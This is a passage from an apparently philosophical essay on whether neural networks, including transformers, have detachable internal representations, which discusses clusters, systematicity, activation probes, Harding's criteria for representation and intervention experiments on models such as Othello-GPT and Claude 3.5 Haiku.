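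Shea ascribes content to clusters mainly because trained networks can often deal with new examples. A list of the old activations doesn't explain this, since a new example produces a new pattern. The success makes sense if the new pattern falls into an old cluster because the new example shares a property with the old ones. The same kind of explanation can account for failure. Shea discusses a network that was supposed to pick out photographs containing tanks but failed badly on a new batch. The researchers, who never published the result, had taken the tank pictures in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to tell them apart by the light.

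Clusters also provide a reply to Ramsey and colleagues' argument that the many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that could be described in terms of units and weights. Two networks with very different weights may sort the same examples into the same groups, and the content would then be vehicle-detachable. For example, in one network with two hidden units, vowels might produce activations near (0.9, 0.1) and consonants near (0.2, 0.8), while in another network the two positions might be swapped.

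However, closeness is an imperfect guide to which points a network treats as the same. If the next layer only adds the two numbers, it can't distinguish (0.9, 0.1) from (0.1, 0.9), although these points are far apart. Shea accepts that layers can bring distant points together, but argues that only closeness ensures similar treatment whatever the weights are. That is reasonable if we know nothing about the weights, but if we know them, it seems better to check which differences the next layer responds to, and this may group the points differently.

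Clusters also don't show whether a state is use-detachable, since a vowel cluster in NETtalk may serve only the step that chooses a sound. In *Moving Beyond Content‐Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Shea describes a basic deep network as a large collection of input-output dispositions. He thinks this is a good model of what people do automatically, but that human-like intelligence needs more.

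### Whether thoughts have parts

Shea's clusters carry whole contents, such as "this is a vowel", and have no parts that stand for "this" and "vowel". He accepts in his thesis that the theory therefore doesn't cover concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks fall short because their representations lack such parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument is that abilities to think come in groups. Anyone who can think that the nurse thanked the pilot can also think that the pilot thanked the nurse. Abilities linked in this way are called systematic, and the link is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different arrangement. Likewise, someone who sees that "A and B" entails "A" can apply this to any two sentences, which suggests a process that responds to the form of the thought. Woydt, Wüst and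 colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, find two requirements in the original paper: representations need parts that combine, and the processes that operate on them need to be sensitive to how the parts are arranged.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the only basic relation between the items that carry content in a neural network is that one causes another to become active. For example, one unit might represent "it is cold and it is wet" and another "it is cold". A connection can make the first activate the second, but the second isn't part of the first. It would be just as easy to build a network that makes this inference but never infers "it is dark" from "it is dark and it is late". They didn't deny that a network could have systematic abilities, since it could implement a system of symbols. But they thought that its internal states would then be "irrelevant for psychological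 theory", because the symbols alone would be enough to explain those abilities.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who works on neural networks, replied that a pattern of activation can have parts of a different sort. In his example, subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee, which includes units for a hot brown liquid, a burnt smell, and contact with porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a pattern that has more to do with dry granules. Coffee is therefore represented by a family of patterns with a good deal in common, rather than by a single pattern that appears everywhere.

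Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the vectors added together to form a representation aren't its parts in the sense that matters. Whenever someone writes "the coffee is cold", they also write "coffee". Fodor and McLaughlin required that a thought's constituents likewise be present whenever the thought is. A sum of vectors doesn't obviously meet this requirement. The state (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), but also of (1, 1) and (2, 3), and of infinitely many other pairs. If only the total is present, only the total can have effects, and the parts are just a convenient way for theorists to describe it.

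The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow for every network. A later layer can measure the amount of one direction in the state, whatever else the state contains, and that amount then has its own effects. The layer can therefore respond to some ways of dividing up the total and not to others. In a transformer, an earlier layer may also have added the component to the residual stream in a separate step. So a component can be present and active within a sum, provided that a later computation uses it.

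This doesn't give Fodor and McLaughlin everything they asked for. Directions in a network are often not at right angles, so reading one also picks up some of another. If a layer reads a state along (1, 0) and something else adds (0.6, 0.8) to that state, the reading goes up by 0.6, although nothing relevant to it has changed. In a written sentence, by contrast, the word "cold" doesn't make "coffee" harder to read.

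If concepts in a network vary with context, as the representation of coffee does in Smolensky's example, they will also be use-detachable only to a degree. A process that learned to respond to the pattern for coffee in cups might respond weakly to the pattern for coffee in cans, because the two patterns are only partly the same.

### Does structured thought need structured vehicles?

Hurley suspects that the demand for inner constituents rests on a mistake. Philosophers know not to assume that a vehicle shares the properties of its content, since the word "red" can be printed in black ink. Hurley therefore asks why a thought with a sentence-like structure should require a vehicle with a sentence-like structure.

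Hurley illustrates this with two characters. A Martian philosopher programmed Mycroft's brain with neatly structured symbols and then lost interest in him. Mycroft does most of his thinking in an armchair. Marlowe has only a neural network without such symbols, but he grew up among speakers, went to school, and constantly talks, reads and acts. Both speak and argue well. Hurley thinks that if either is merely imitating thought, it is Mycroft. Much of the structure that explains Marlowe's abilities is in the language around him.

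Hurley's example makes it hard to insist, before looking inside Marlowe, that he can't be thinking. It is less effective against the argument from systematicity, which appeals to what would explain an ability, not to what a thought should look like. By Hurley's own distinction, Marlowe's upbringing explains why he can understand such sentences at all, but not how he responds correctly to a particular new one. Something in him has to keep track of who thanked whom. Hurley agrees that the internal structure is an empirical matter, and it may turn out to be very unlike a sentence.

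Behaviour gives some evidence about whether a network stores separate representations. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses a toy language, borrowed from Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another might have learned all hundred sentences separately. Both would do equally well on those sentences. Evans suggested teaching them one sentence containing a new name. Only the first speaker could then understand the name with the other nine predicates.

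Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave a transformer a harder test of this kind in 2023. Each problem was a small invented language whose words stood for colours or for operations, such as repeating what came before. Given some examples, the network had to translate new phrases into rows of colours. Lake and Baroni had already trained it on many other invented languages, and they reported that it generalised about as systematically as people do.

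Woydt and colleagues reran the same trained network ten times on each question. On the three invented languages where it did worst, it answered 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly. In the first, it kept confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "three times". The researchers also found that 179 of 200 validation problems used combinations of operations that had already appeared in training, with only the labels changed. The network may therefore have recognised familiar combinations under new names.

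The second finding matters more than the first, because the worst few results are bound to be poor and people make odd mistakes too. Woydt and colleagues conclude that networks don't yet meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's criteria. Russin and colleagues are more optimistic. They think that practice on many related problems can teach a network to recombine what it has learned, and that training a language model on a huge range of text may have a similar effect. They cite what such models can already do, including writing original programs. But even perfect scores wouldn't show whether the network recombines separate parts or produces its answers some other way, so this evidence can't settle what the vehicles are like.

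### Hardware and formats

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that facts about neurons help determine which cognitive processes are possible, because a process can only run on a system whose components can carry it out. He therefore objects to dismissing these facts as facts about implementation, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's view allows. He separates the claim that some mental states represent in a language-like way from Fodor's more specific claim that the brain processes such states digitally, as a computer processes strings of symbols. He holds that what is known about neurons rules out Fodor's version but leaves room for a "nonclassical" language of thought, in which some neural states mirror part of the structure of natural language but encode information nondigitally. The brain would process these states by computations that depend on many features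 besides syntax.

If Piccinini is right, a brain could have language-like vehicles that fail Fodor and McLaughlin's test, so Fodor's symbols and no structure at all are not the only options. He doesn't offer a detailed model of how this would work, so it is hard to say how separate such vehicles would be.

His argument also doesn't carry over directly to artificial networks. They run on digital chips, which can process strings of symbols. But the same chips can run an address book or a transformer, so we can learn very little from the hardware in this case. The level that matters is what Piccinini calls architecture, the components that do the computing and how they fit together. In a transformer, those components are the attention heads and MLPs.

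Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, doubts that the question has one answer even for a single transformer. He distinguishes the contents stored in the weights from those of the activations that pass through the network, and argues that a model contains several kinds of representational vehicle. Some are arbitrary labels, such as the number a program assigns to a token, which may be unrelated to the token's meaning. Others are directions, and distances between activations can also represent things, much as the distance between two dots on a map represents the distance between two towns.

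A relation of this last kind is a vehicle only if some operation uses it. The arrangement of dots on a map doesn't help someone who reads only the list of place names. Mallory argues that attention is such an operation, because attention heads compare the vectors at different positions. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress what they have read into one running state and have no step that makes such comparisons. Two networks could therefore contain the same information in the relations between their states, while only one could use it.

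A transformer's weights might be thoroughly superposed while the directions in its residual stream are fairly separate. Ramsey and colleagues would then be right about the weights but wrong about the residual stream.

### The same picture from different networks

How separate a network's representations are may also depend on how the network acquired them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that produce the same image. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its brightness or colour, so running it on every point draws the image. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other learned to copy the finished image in the usual way, by adjusting all its weights to reduce the error.

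The networks produced practically identical images but were organised differently inside. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth or make one eye wink, while the rest stayed a recognisable skull. Similar changes to the other network mostly distorted the picture in ways that made no particular sense. Kumar and colleagues call this other network's organisation "fractured" because it works out the same thing, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected places when it could have done so once. They also call it "entangled" because features that ought to vary independently, such as the mouth and the eyes, change together.

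Both faults would make representations less detachable. If a representation is fractured, each process may have its own copy instead of sharing one. If it is entangled, a new process can't use the information about the mouth without also getting some about the eyes.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing the mouth separately from the eyes, whereas a language model has to describe Paris in a vast number of contexts. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models share the problem. Their comparison still casts some doubt on how much we can learn from Network A. Ramsey and colleagues also trained it by the usual method, on sixteen sentences with a single question about each, so its lack of separable parts may have been due to its training rather than to its being a network.

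## What an activation probe can and cannot show

If a transformer keeps separate representations anywhere, the residual stream is the most likely place. Researchers usually start looking there with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the network's activations without changing the network. For example, a probe could take the activations at a city's name and output the probability that the city is in France. Many such probes work very well, but that doesn't show that the network represents the property, because the probe isn't part of the network and may use information that the network ignores.

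### Training and scoring a probe

The simplest probe for a yes-or-no property is linear. For a state h it computes

p = σ(w · h + k), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list with one number for each entry of h, k is a single number, and σ turns any score into a probability. For a property with more than two values, the probe has a separate w for each value and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

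To train the probe, researchers run the network on many inputs with known labels and store the activations at one layer and position. They set some of these aside for testing and adjust w and k on the rest to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each input is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Suppose w is (2, −1), k is −1 and the state for some city is (2, 1). The score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the probe gives "French" a probability of 0.88. The loss is 0.18 bits if the city is French and 3.07 bits if it isn't, because confident mistakes produce a large loss. Researchers judge the probe by its average loss, or its share of correct answers, on the inputs they set aside.

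Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a probe's loss to put a lower limit on the mutual information between the state and the label. A probe's expected loss can't be smaller than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the state is known. If half the cities are French, the uncertainty before the state is known is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the state carries at least about 0.8 bits about whether a city is French. An average loss of 0.9 bits shows only that the state carries at least about 0.1 bits, and it may carry the whole bit in a form that this probe can't use.

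The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the kind of probe and the data used to train and test it, as well as on the network. A probe trained only on large European cities may fail on French villages.

### Two networks with the same hidden state

Suppose two networks have the same hidden state, (a, b), where a and b are each +1 or −1 depending on the input. Network 1 outputs a, and Network 2 outputs a × b. A linear probe for b with w = (0, 5) and k = 0 gives the correct value a probability above 0.99 for every input, so its accuracy is 100% in both networks. The table shows what happens when a researcher reverses the sign of b and lets each network finish its computation.

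| State (a, b) | Network 1, before and after | Network 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| (1, −1) | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |

Reversing b always changes the output of Network 2 and never changes the output of Network 1. The probe can't detect this difference because its only input is the hidden state, which is the same in both networks. In Network 1, nothing uses b except the probe, which the researcher added. A successful probe therefore shows that b can be read from the hidden state, but not whether anything in the network reads it.

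Real networks also contain information that their tasks don't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined networks on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which certain linguistic properties couldn't help with the task. Probes still recovered those properties reliably. In an artificial test, networks even encoded information that was random noise relative to their task.

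A network may also use some information on one occasion and ignore it on another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When other researchers altered the activations so that a square appeared to belong to the other player, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But Yetman notes that late in a game the network often computes its move before it has computed the state of the board, probably because by then nearly every empty square is a legal move. A probe could still recover the board at that stage, even though the move hadn't depended on it.

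### Probes that do the work themselves

A different problem is that a powerful probe may compute the property itself. A probe that can multiply would score 100% for a × b in Network 1, which never multiplies anything. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the same worry about Othello-GPT. Its activations may contain only the list of moves so far, and the probe may have learned enough of the rules to work out the board. In the extreme case, researchers wouldn't need the network at all, because a powerful enough probe could compute everything the network computes about a prompt from the prompt itself.

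A powerful probe may find information that the network can't use, so the usual remedy is to keep the probe weak. Harding suggests considering only linear probes and, among equally successful ones of the same kind, only the smallest. Yetman compares this to a treasure hunt, in which an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can, but not necessarily those that a cleverer adult can. He concludes that if a carefully chosen probe succeeds, the network can use the information.

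That is true of what a network could learn to do. But Network 1 has finished training, and its fixed weights give it no way to use b, even though the simplest possible probe can read b. The treasure hunter could follow the clues if he looked at them, whereas Network 1 would need different weights to use b.

It is also hard to tell from a probe's size alone whether it is weak enough. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which test how well a probe can memorise. A researcher might give every word a random label, so that "cat" always counts as type 3 and "run" as type 1. The network can't have computed these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which. *Probes and Validity*, a set of notes on the method, defines the selectivity gap as the score on the real task minus the score on the control. If a probe for parts of speech scores 97% on the real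 task and 92% on the control, the gap is 5 points, and memorising could explain most of the success. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control is much more convincing.

A small gap doesn't show that the information is missing, though. In the example above, a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 ways of labelling the four states, and it can get three of the four states right in the other two. It would therefore average about 97% on random labels, so the probe for b has a gap of only 3 points even though b is very easy to read. The control is uninformative here because the example has too few states.

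Another safeguard compares the state with a baseline. Most occurrences of "dog" are nouns, so a probe that only recognises words will often get the part of speech right. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measured what a state adds once the word is known. A layer might keep what the context reveals about a word but lose the word's identity. An ordinary comparison could then rank the layer below the baseline even though it contains information the baseline lacks. With the new measure, they found that parts of speech were accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought.

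Researchers can also test a probe on new kinds of input. Suppose a and b happen to be equal in all the data. A probe that reads a will score 100% as a probe for b on both the training and test inputs, because those inputs come from the same source. Only inputs where a and b differ would reveal the mistake, and the probe would get all of them wrong.

A probe that passes all these tests may still be reading information the network doesn't use. The tests can show that the information is in the activations and that the probe didn't have to compute it, but they don't measure what happens after the probed layer.

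### What a failed probe leaves open

Network 2 computes a × b from (a, b) in its next step, but no linear probe can read a × b from (a, b). The probe's score, w₁a + w₂b + k, would have to be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two scores in each pair add up to 2k, so k would have to be both positive and negative. At best, a linear probe gets three of the four states right.

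Othello-GPT is a similar case. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and only non-linear probes worked. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict whether each square belonged to the player about to move, belonged to the opponent or was empty, and these succeeded. A piece's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on whose turn it is. If m is +1 for the mover's own pieces and −1 for the opponent's, and t is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then a piece is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe can't compute this product from m and t. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to predict colour, while the network represents pieces as belonging to the mover or the opponent.

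A probe may also fail because the direction that represents the content has changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a probe trained on a network at one stage of training works less well at a later stage, partly because directions drift as training continues. The network could still represent the same content at the later stage, but in a different direction.

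For these reasons, Yetman thinks that a probe's success is good evidence that information is present, but that a single probe's failure is poor evidence that it is absent. If many different probes all fail, he thinks the evidence of absence is strong but not conclusive.

An activation probe can't find an assumption that a network makes whatever the input, which would include many of the tacit beliefs that philosophers disagree about. A probe learns from differences between inputs. Dennett's chess program, for example, "thinks it should get its queen out early" in every game it plays, so every position would have the same label and no state could carry information about it. To look for the inner basis of such an assumption, researchers would have to compare networks that have it with networks that don't.

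### Information, use and misrepresentation

Since a probe alone can't establish that a network represents something, Harding adds further requirements. She divides a network into an upstream part, which produces a state, and a downstream part, which computes the output from it. She then suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** The pattern carries information about Z.
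- **Use:** The system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** A state can, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

She intends the criteria to suit several theories of representation, including those that emphasise the consumer, and doesn't offer them as a complete theory. She uses "pattern" to mean the whole set of states that a task produces, because a single state is informative only relative to some way of decoding it.

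A successful probe satisfies the information criterion. To test whether the system uses the information about Z, researchers need to remove it, leave everything else in place, and see whether the system does worse. But they don't know how the downstream part of the system decodes the information, so they can't tell directly whether they have removed what that part relies on. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the downstream part. The change must make every successful probe that might plausibly resemble that part less certain about Z, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly the same.

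In the two small networks, setting b to 0 would do this. The probe for b then gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and a probe for a is still perfectly accurate. Network 1 performs as well as before, but Network 2 outputs 0 every time. By Harding's test, only Network 2 uses b.

Removing one piece of information while leaving everything else in place is much harder in a language model. One of Harding's examples is the sentence "The man with the children waves at us", with the verb hidden. If a model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" because it represents "man" as singular, removing the information about number should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same activations may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, which shows that the verb goes with "man" and not with "children". Damaging that information could have the same effect.

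The third criterion is needed to explain errors. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. If a probe on the model's activations also outputs "verb", that somewhat supports the idea, but the error could be in the probe. On Harding's account, the state is incorrect if it leads the downstream part to process the word as a verb, so misrepresentation depends on use. If b came out wrong in Network 1, a probe would output the wrong value, but the network would not be making a mistake.

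Yetman leaves out the criterion that a representation must be able to be wrong. He describes a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about every other street. The map works for a driver who stays on the highways, so inaccuracy doesn't always explain failure. That is a fair point about explanation, but the criterion only requires that error be possible. The map meets it, because it misrepresents the side streets and would mislead a driver who used them.

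### Can a representation depend on use and still be detachable?

Even if a state represents something only because a process uses it, the representation can still be detachable, because the state may not need any particular process to use it. Similarly, a banknote is money only as long as people accept it, but it is still money when any one shop closes.

In Network 2, however, b has only one consumer, the multiplication. Without it, b would be as idle as it is in Network 1, so b's status as a representation depends entirely on that step. Attaching a probe gives b a second consumer, which makes it use-detachable under a literal reading of the earlier definition. But by that standard, any state would become use-detachable as soon as somebody trained a successful probe on it, so it is better to specify the consumers. A successful weak probe shows that b is use-detachable relative to readers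 that researchers could add, but not whether the network already contains several.

The weaker result is still useful because it rules out the possibility that only the information's original consumer can decode it, as with the encrypted file that Baker and colleagues describe. If a linear probe can read a state, another part of the network could easily learn to use it.

On Fodor's theory, b could have content even in Network 1, but on Millikan's it might have none until a probe uses it, and its content would then depend on what the probe is for. A researcher who followed Millikan would need to be especially careful not to attribute content to the network that came from the probe's labels.

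Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. They can show, for example, that a network represents the number of a noun for the task of choosing a verb. Yetman considers this too narrow, because someone with a map of Toronto can use it to get between any two points in the city, and having it should help explain all those journeys. His more general notion is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a representation, but Harding's version seems more useful for investigating detachability because it doesn't build a range of uses into the definition. Researchers can apply it to one task after another and see whether the same state passes each time.

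### Do language models mark statements as true?

A typical probe detects a concept, such as *cat*. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with detecting a whole proposition, such as *the cat sat on the mat*. Detecting the concepts in a text doesn't show how they are related. Separate probes for Greg, Rosa, Italy and Peru would give the same results whether the text said that Greg lives in Italy and Rosa in Peru, or that Greg lives in Peru and Rosa in Italy. The paper describes 2024 work by Feng and colleagues that combined probes to recover whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

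A system could represent that proposition without believing it, since people also represent what they doubt or imagine. An internal label for truth might distinguish belief from these other cases. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, argued that language models do distinguish internally between true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this claim in a 2024 study, which Yetman describes. They trained probes on activations of the model LLaMA, using six sets of true and false statements, and the probes classified between 72.2% and 97.3% of the statements correctly. Accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes did poorly on negated statements even when their training had included other negated examples. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature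 that goes along with truth in the original sets.

A score below chance suggests what such a feature might be. A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so one that is usually wrong must be responding to something. Suppose a model's state contains m, which is +1 if the city and country in a sentence match and −1 if they don't. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" then have the same m. If a probe trained on affirmative statements reads m correctly 90% of the time, it will classify 90% of those statements correctly but only 10% of their negations. To get both kinds right, it would have to reverse its answer whenever the sentence contains "not".

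This explanation is possible, but the experiment did not establish it. The result also does not show that LLaMA never computes whether a negated statement is true. It might do so at another layer or in a form the probes missed.

Yetman accepts the concern but thinks such probes are still informative, because a state that tracks m also tracks truth to some extent. He compares this to vision, where cells early in the visual system respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their activity as information about objects. The comparison supports him only if later layers use m as information about truth. There is plenty of independent evidence that people go on to recognise objects, but whether a language model does anything comparable with m is the question in dispute.

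More recent work has made probes and related methods more useful, but it hasn't settled whether models use what probes detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in a 2025 benchmark, probes detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders, which look for meaningful directions without using labels. Researchers also use probes to detect a model's tendency to refuse requests, or behaviour deliberately hidden in it. A probe can work well for this even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects, just as a doctor can diagnose an illness from a harmless rash.

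Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that methods without labels partly address the worry that probes find information the model doesn't use, because the features come from the model's own activations and not from a classifier imposed from outside. They mention sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. But a direction can be prominent in the activations and still have no effect on the output, as b would be in Network 1. An activation oracle may make the problem worse, because a language model is a very powerful probe and could well work out an answer that the other model never computed.

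As of 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether models distinguish truth from falsity in the way belief may require. They suggest that a model might have to systematically label sentences as true or false and use the labels to determine what text it produces. They still conclude that language models have robust internal representations, based on probes combined with interventions in cases such as Othello-GPT. They are more cautious about belief, partly because a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. Yetman takes no position on belief, but he notes that Herrmann and Levinstein's account of belief in language models requires accuracy, coherence and uniformity as well as use.

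The state that tracks m would be a poor candidate by these standards. If it were a label for truth, the model would inconsistently count both "Paris is in France" and its negation as true. But a model might have beliefs without any such label, since a symbol can be in Fodor's belief box without being marked as true. The failure of truth probes is therefore stronger evidence against one way of finding beliefs than against the existence of beliefs in the model.

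### What the three views predict

Fodor, Carruthers and the defenders of thought without a vehicle developed their views with people in mind, so any prediction about probes has to be reconstructed from those views. The predictions in the table are for a case in which a model can be said to think that a city is in France, and researchers train a probe for this content on its activations.

| View | If the probe succeeds | If the probe fails |
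|---|---|---|
| Fodor: reasoning operates on inner symbols | Expected when the content takes part in reasoning, because its symbol must differ in form from others. Success doesn't show that the symbol has parts. | Expected if the belief is tacit. Otherwise the symbol may have a form that this probe can't detect. |
| Carruthers: some thoughts have sentences as vehicles and others have non-verbal vehicles | Expected for either kind of vehicle. If the vehicle is a sentence, the probe may work in only one language. | The researchers may have looked for a non-verbal state when a sentence carries the thought, or the other way round. |
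| Vehicle-less thought: no particular state carries the content | Possible, because a state can correlate with a thought without carrying it. The correlation should break down in new contexts. | Expected, because there is no vehicle to find. |

All three views are compatible with a probe succeeding or failing. A single result is usually weak evidence for one view over the others, because it is rarely much more likely on that view.

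A probe can succeed even if thought is vehicle-less. Suppose a model's answers change whenever the country changes in an otherwise identical prompt. Later layers depend entirely on the activations they receive, so those activations, taken together, must differ too. A powerful enough probe on all of them could therefore find the difference, whatever the correct theory of thought. This does not contradict the vehicle-less view, which is about particular components.

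In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) treat which contents a model represents and what the vehicles of those contents are as separate lines of research. A probe on the whole state gives evidence mainly about the first. To make progress on the second, researchers would have to find a smaller part of the state, such as one direction, from which the probe can still read the content, and then show that changing that part removes this content and few others.

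The views do differ about what should happen over a longer series of tests. If one direction keeps tracking the content in negated sentences, questions and unfamiliar texts, that counts against the claim that thoughts have no stable vehicles. The claim becomes more plausible if every candidate direction fails in some context while the model's answers stay correct. The truth probes failed on negation, as a follower of Sedivy might expect, but Fodor could equally say that they had found the wrong symbol.

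Tests in several languages could help distinguish Fodor's view from the view that sentences are the vehicles. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same features were active for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese. For those concepts, at least, the vehicle doesn't seem to be a sentence in any one language.

Researchers can also use a probe to choose what to change in an intervention, since its weights w define a direction along which they can push the state. But if the probe detects the wrong variable, the intervention can mislead them. Suppose again that a and b are equal in all the data, so that a probe meant for b has learned to detect a. A researcher who uses its weights to intervene on Network 1 will reverse a, see the output change, and wrongly conclude that the network uses b.

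## Whether one internal state serves several computations

To find out what a network uses, researchers change one of its internal states and let the rest of the computation run. If the same change alters the answers to several questions, each to match the new content, one state may be serving several computations. But the network could also hold several copies of the information, and some interventions produce effects that never occur when the network runs normally.

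### How an intervention works

The simplest intervention copies a state from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, explain it with prompts about two landmarks:

1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one part, such as the residual stream at some layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activation with the stored one.
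3. Check whether the answer is now "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If the result is positive, that part of the network matters for recalling where a landmark is. But the stored activation holds everything the part carried about the first prompt, perhaps including that the landmark is a tower, so the result doesn't show which piece of information made the difference.

Adding a direction is more selective. Researchers replace h with h + αv, as described earlier, or remove v from the state, which they call ablation. Choosing α is difficult because a large value can take the state far outside its normal range.

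A third method changes the amount of a direction v in one input's state to match the amount in another's. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), and the states are (3, 4) for the Eiffel Tower and (3, −1) for the Colosseum. The amounts of v in these states are 5 and 1, so a researcher adds 4v to the Colosseum's state and gets (5.4, 2.2). The amount of v in the new state is 5, and the component at right angles to v hasn't changed. In a variant with two directions, such as one for France and one for China, researchers measure the amount of each in a state and swap the two amounts.

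### One state or two copies

Suppose Networks 3 and 4 have the same hidden state, (a, b₁, b₂), where b₁ and b₂ both equal b for every input, and the same two outputs, X = a × b and Y = b. In Network 3, both outputs use b₁ and neither uses b₂. In Network 4, X uses b₁ and Y uses b₂. Because the hidden states are identical, no probe can tell the networks apart. The table shows what interventions do when the state is (1, 1, 1).

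| Change | Network 3: X, Y | Network 4: X, Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Reverse b₁ | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Reverse b₂ | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Reverse both | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Reversing b₁ alone shows that two computations use it in Network 3 but only one does in Network 4. Reversing b₁ and b₂ together gives the same result in both networks. This matters in practice because a probe trained to read b may well rely on both copies equally. Its weights then define a single direction that runs through both copies, so a swap along that direction reverses both. Both outputs change as a result, and they appear to share one state even in Network 4.

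Because the copies always agree, a researcher can tell the networks apart only by creating a state that no input produces, such as (1, −1, 1), or by working out from the weights which output depends on which copy. Working it out from the weights is easy with three numbers but hard in a language model.

### Fodor's theory of concepts as a set of tests

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned several of Fodor's requirements into experiments. They generated images in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for example, had smooth ovals arranged horizontally. They ran five image networks on these images and trained linear classifiers on the resulting states, some to name the class and others to detect simple concepts such as "oval". To remove a concept,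 they deleted the direction that best separated its instances.

| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The class name depends on the features that define the class. | Passed, with about 98% of names correct |
| Types | A detector for "vertical" also works in combinations it wasn't trained on. | Passed, with about 75% correct even when training used one class per concept |
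| Modularity | After the removal of layout, shape and outline are still readable. | Largely passed |
| Causation | After the removal of layout, the classifier can't distinguish classes that differ only in layout. | Failed by all five networks |

In the last test, the classifier that named the classes still got the layout right far more often than chance, although the layout detectors no longer worked. Removing further directions made the classifier worse at everything, including shape and outline. Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the classifier relied on a different part of the state from the detectors. One possibility they suggest is that the network has a separate symbol for the whole combination as well as symbols for "oval" and "horizontal". For Fodor, a complex concept must contain its parts, so a symbol for "dax" that could occur without "oval" would not meet this requirement.

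Lovering and Pavlick also checked earlier layers for signs that the simple concepts lead to the complex ones. Simple concepts became readable before the class did, and the overall error rates were similar, but the errors mostly fell on different images until the final layer. If a detector mistook a dax's ovals for rectangles, the class prediction at that layer often didn't show the corresponding mistake. They call this inconclusive, since the detector's output and the class prediction could both have been guesses.

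The failed test looks much like Network 4, where the detectors read b₁ and the classifier reads b₂. The failure is weak evidence against Fodor-style parts, because deleting one direction can easily leave a second copy intact. Three of the networks had also never learned the invented names, and the researchers supplied the classifier. For those networks, the test shows which information the added classifier relied on, not how the network's own later computations use it.

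### Replacing "Texas"

By 2025, researchers could test computations that a language model had learned on its own. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, with 30 million features, to approximate what the MLPs in Claude 3.5 Haiku compute. They used it to guess which features had contributed to an answer, then tested the guesses by changing those features in Claude itself.

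Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the researchers' reconstruction, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that prepare the model to name a capital. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the two-step one.

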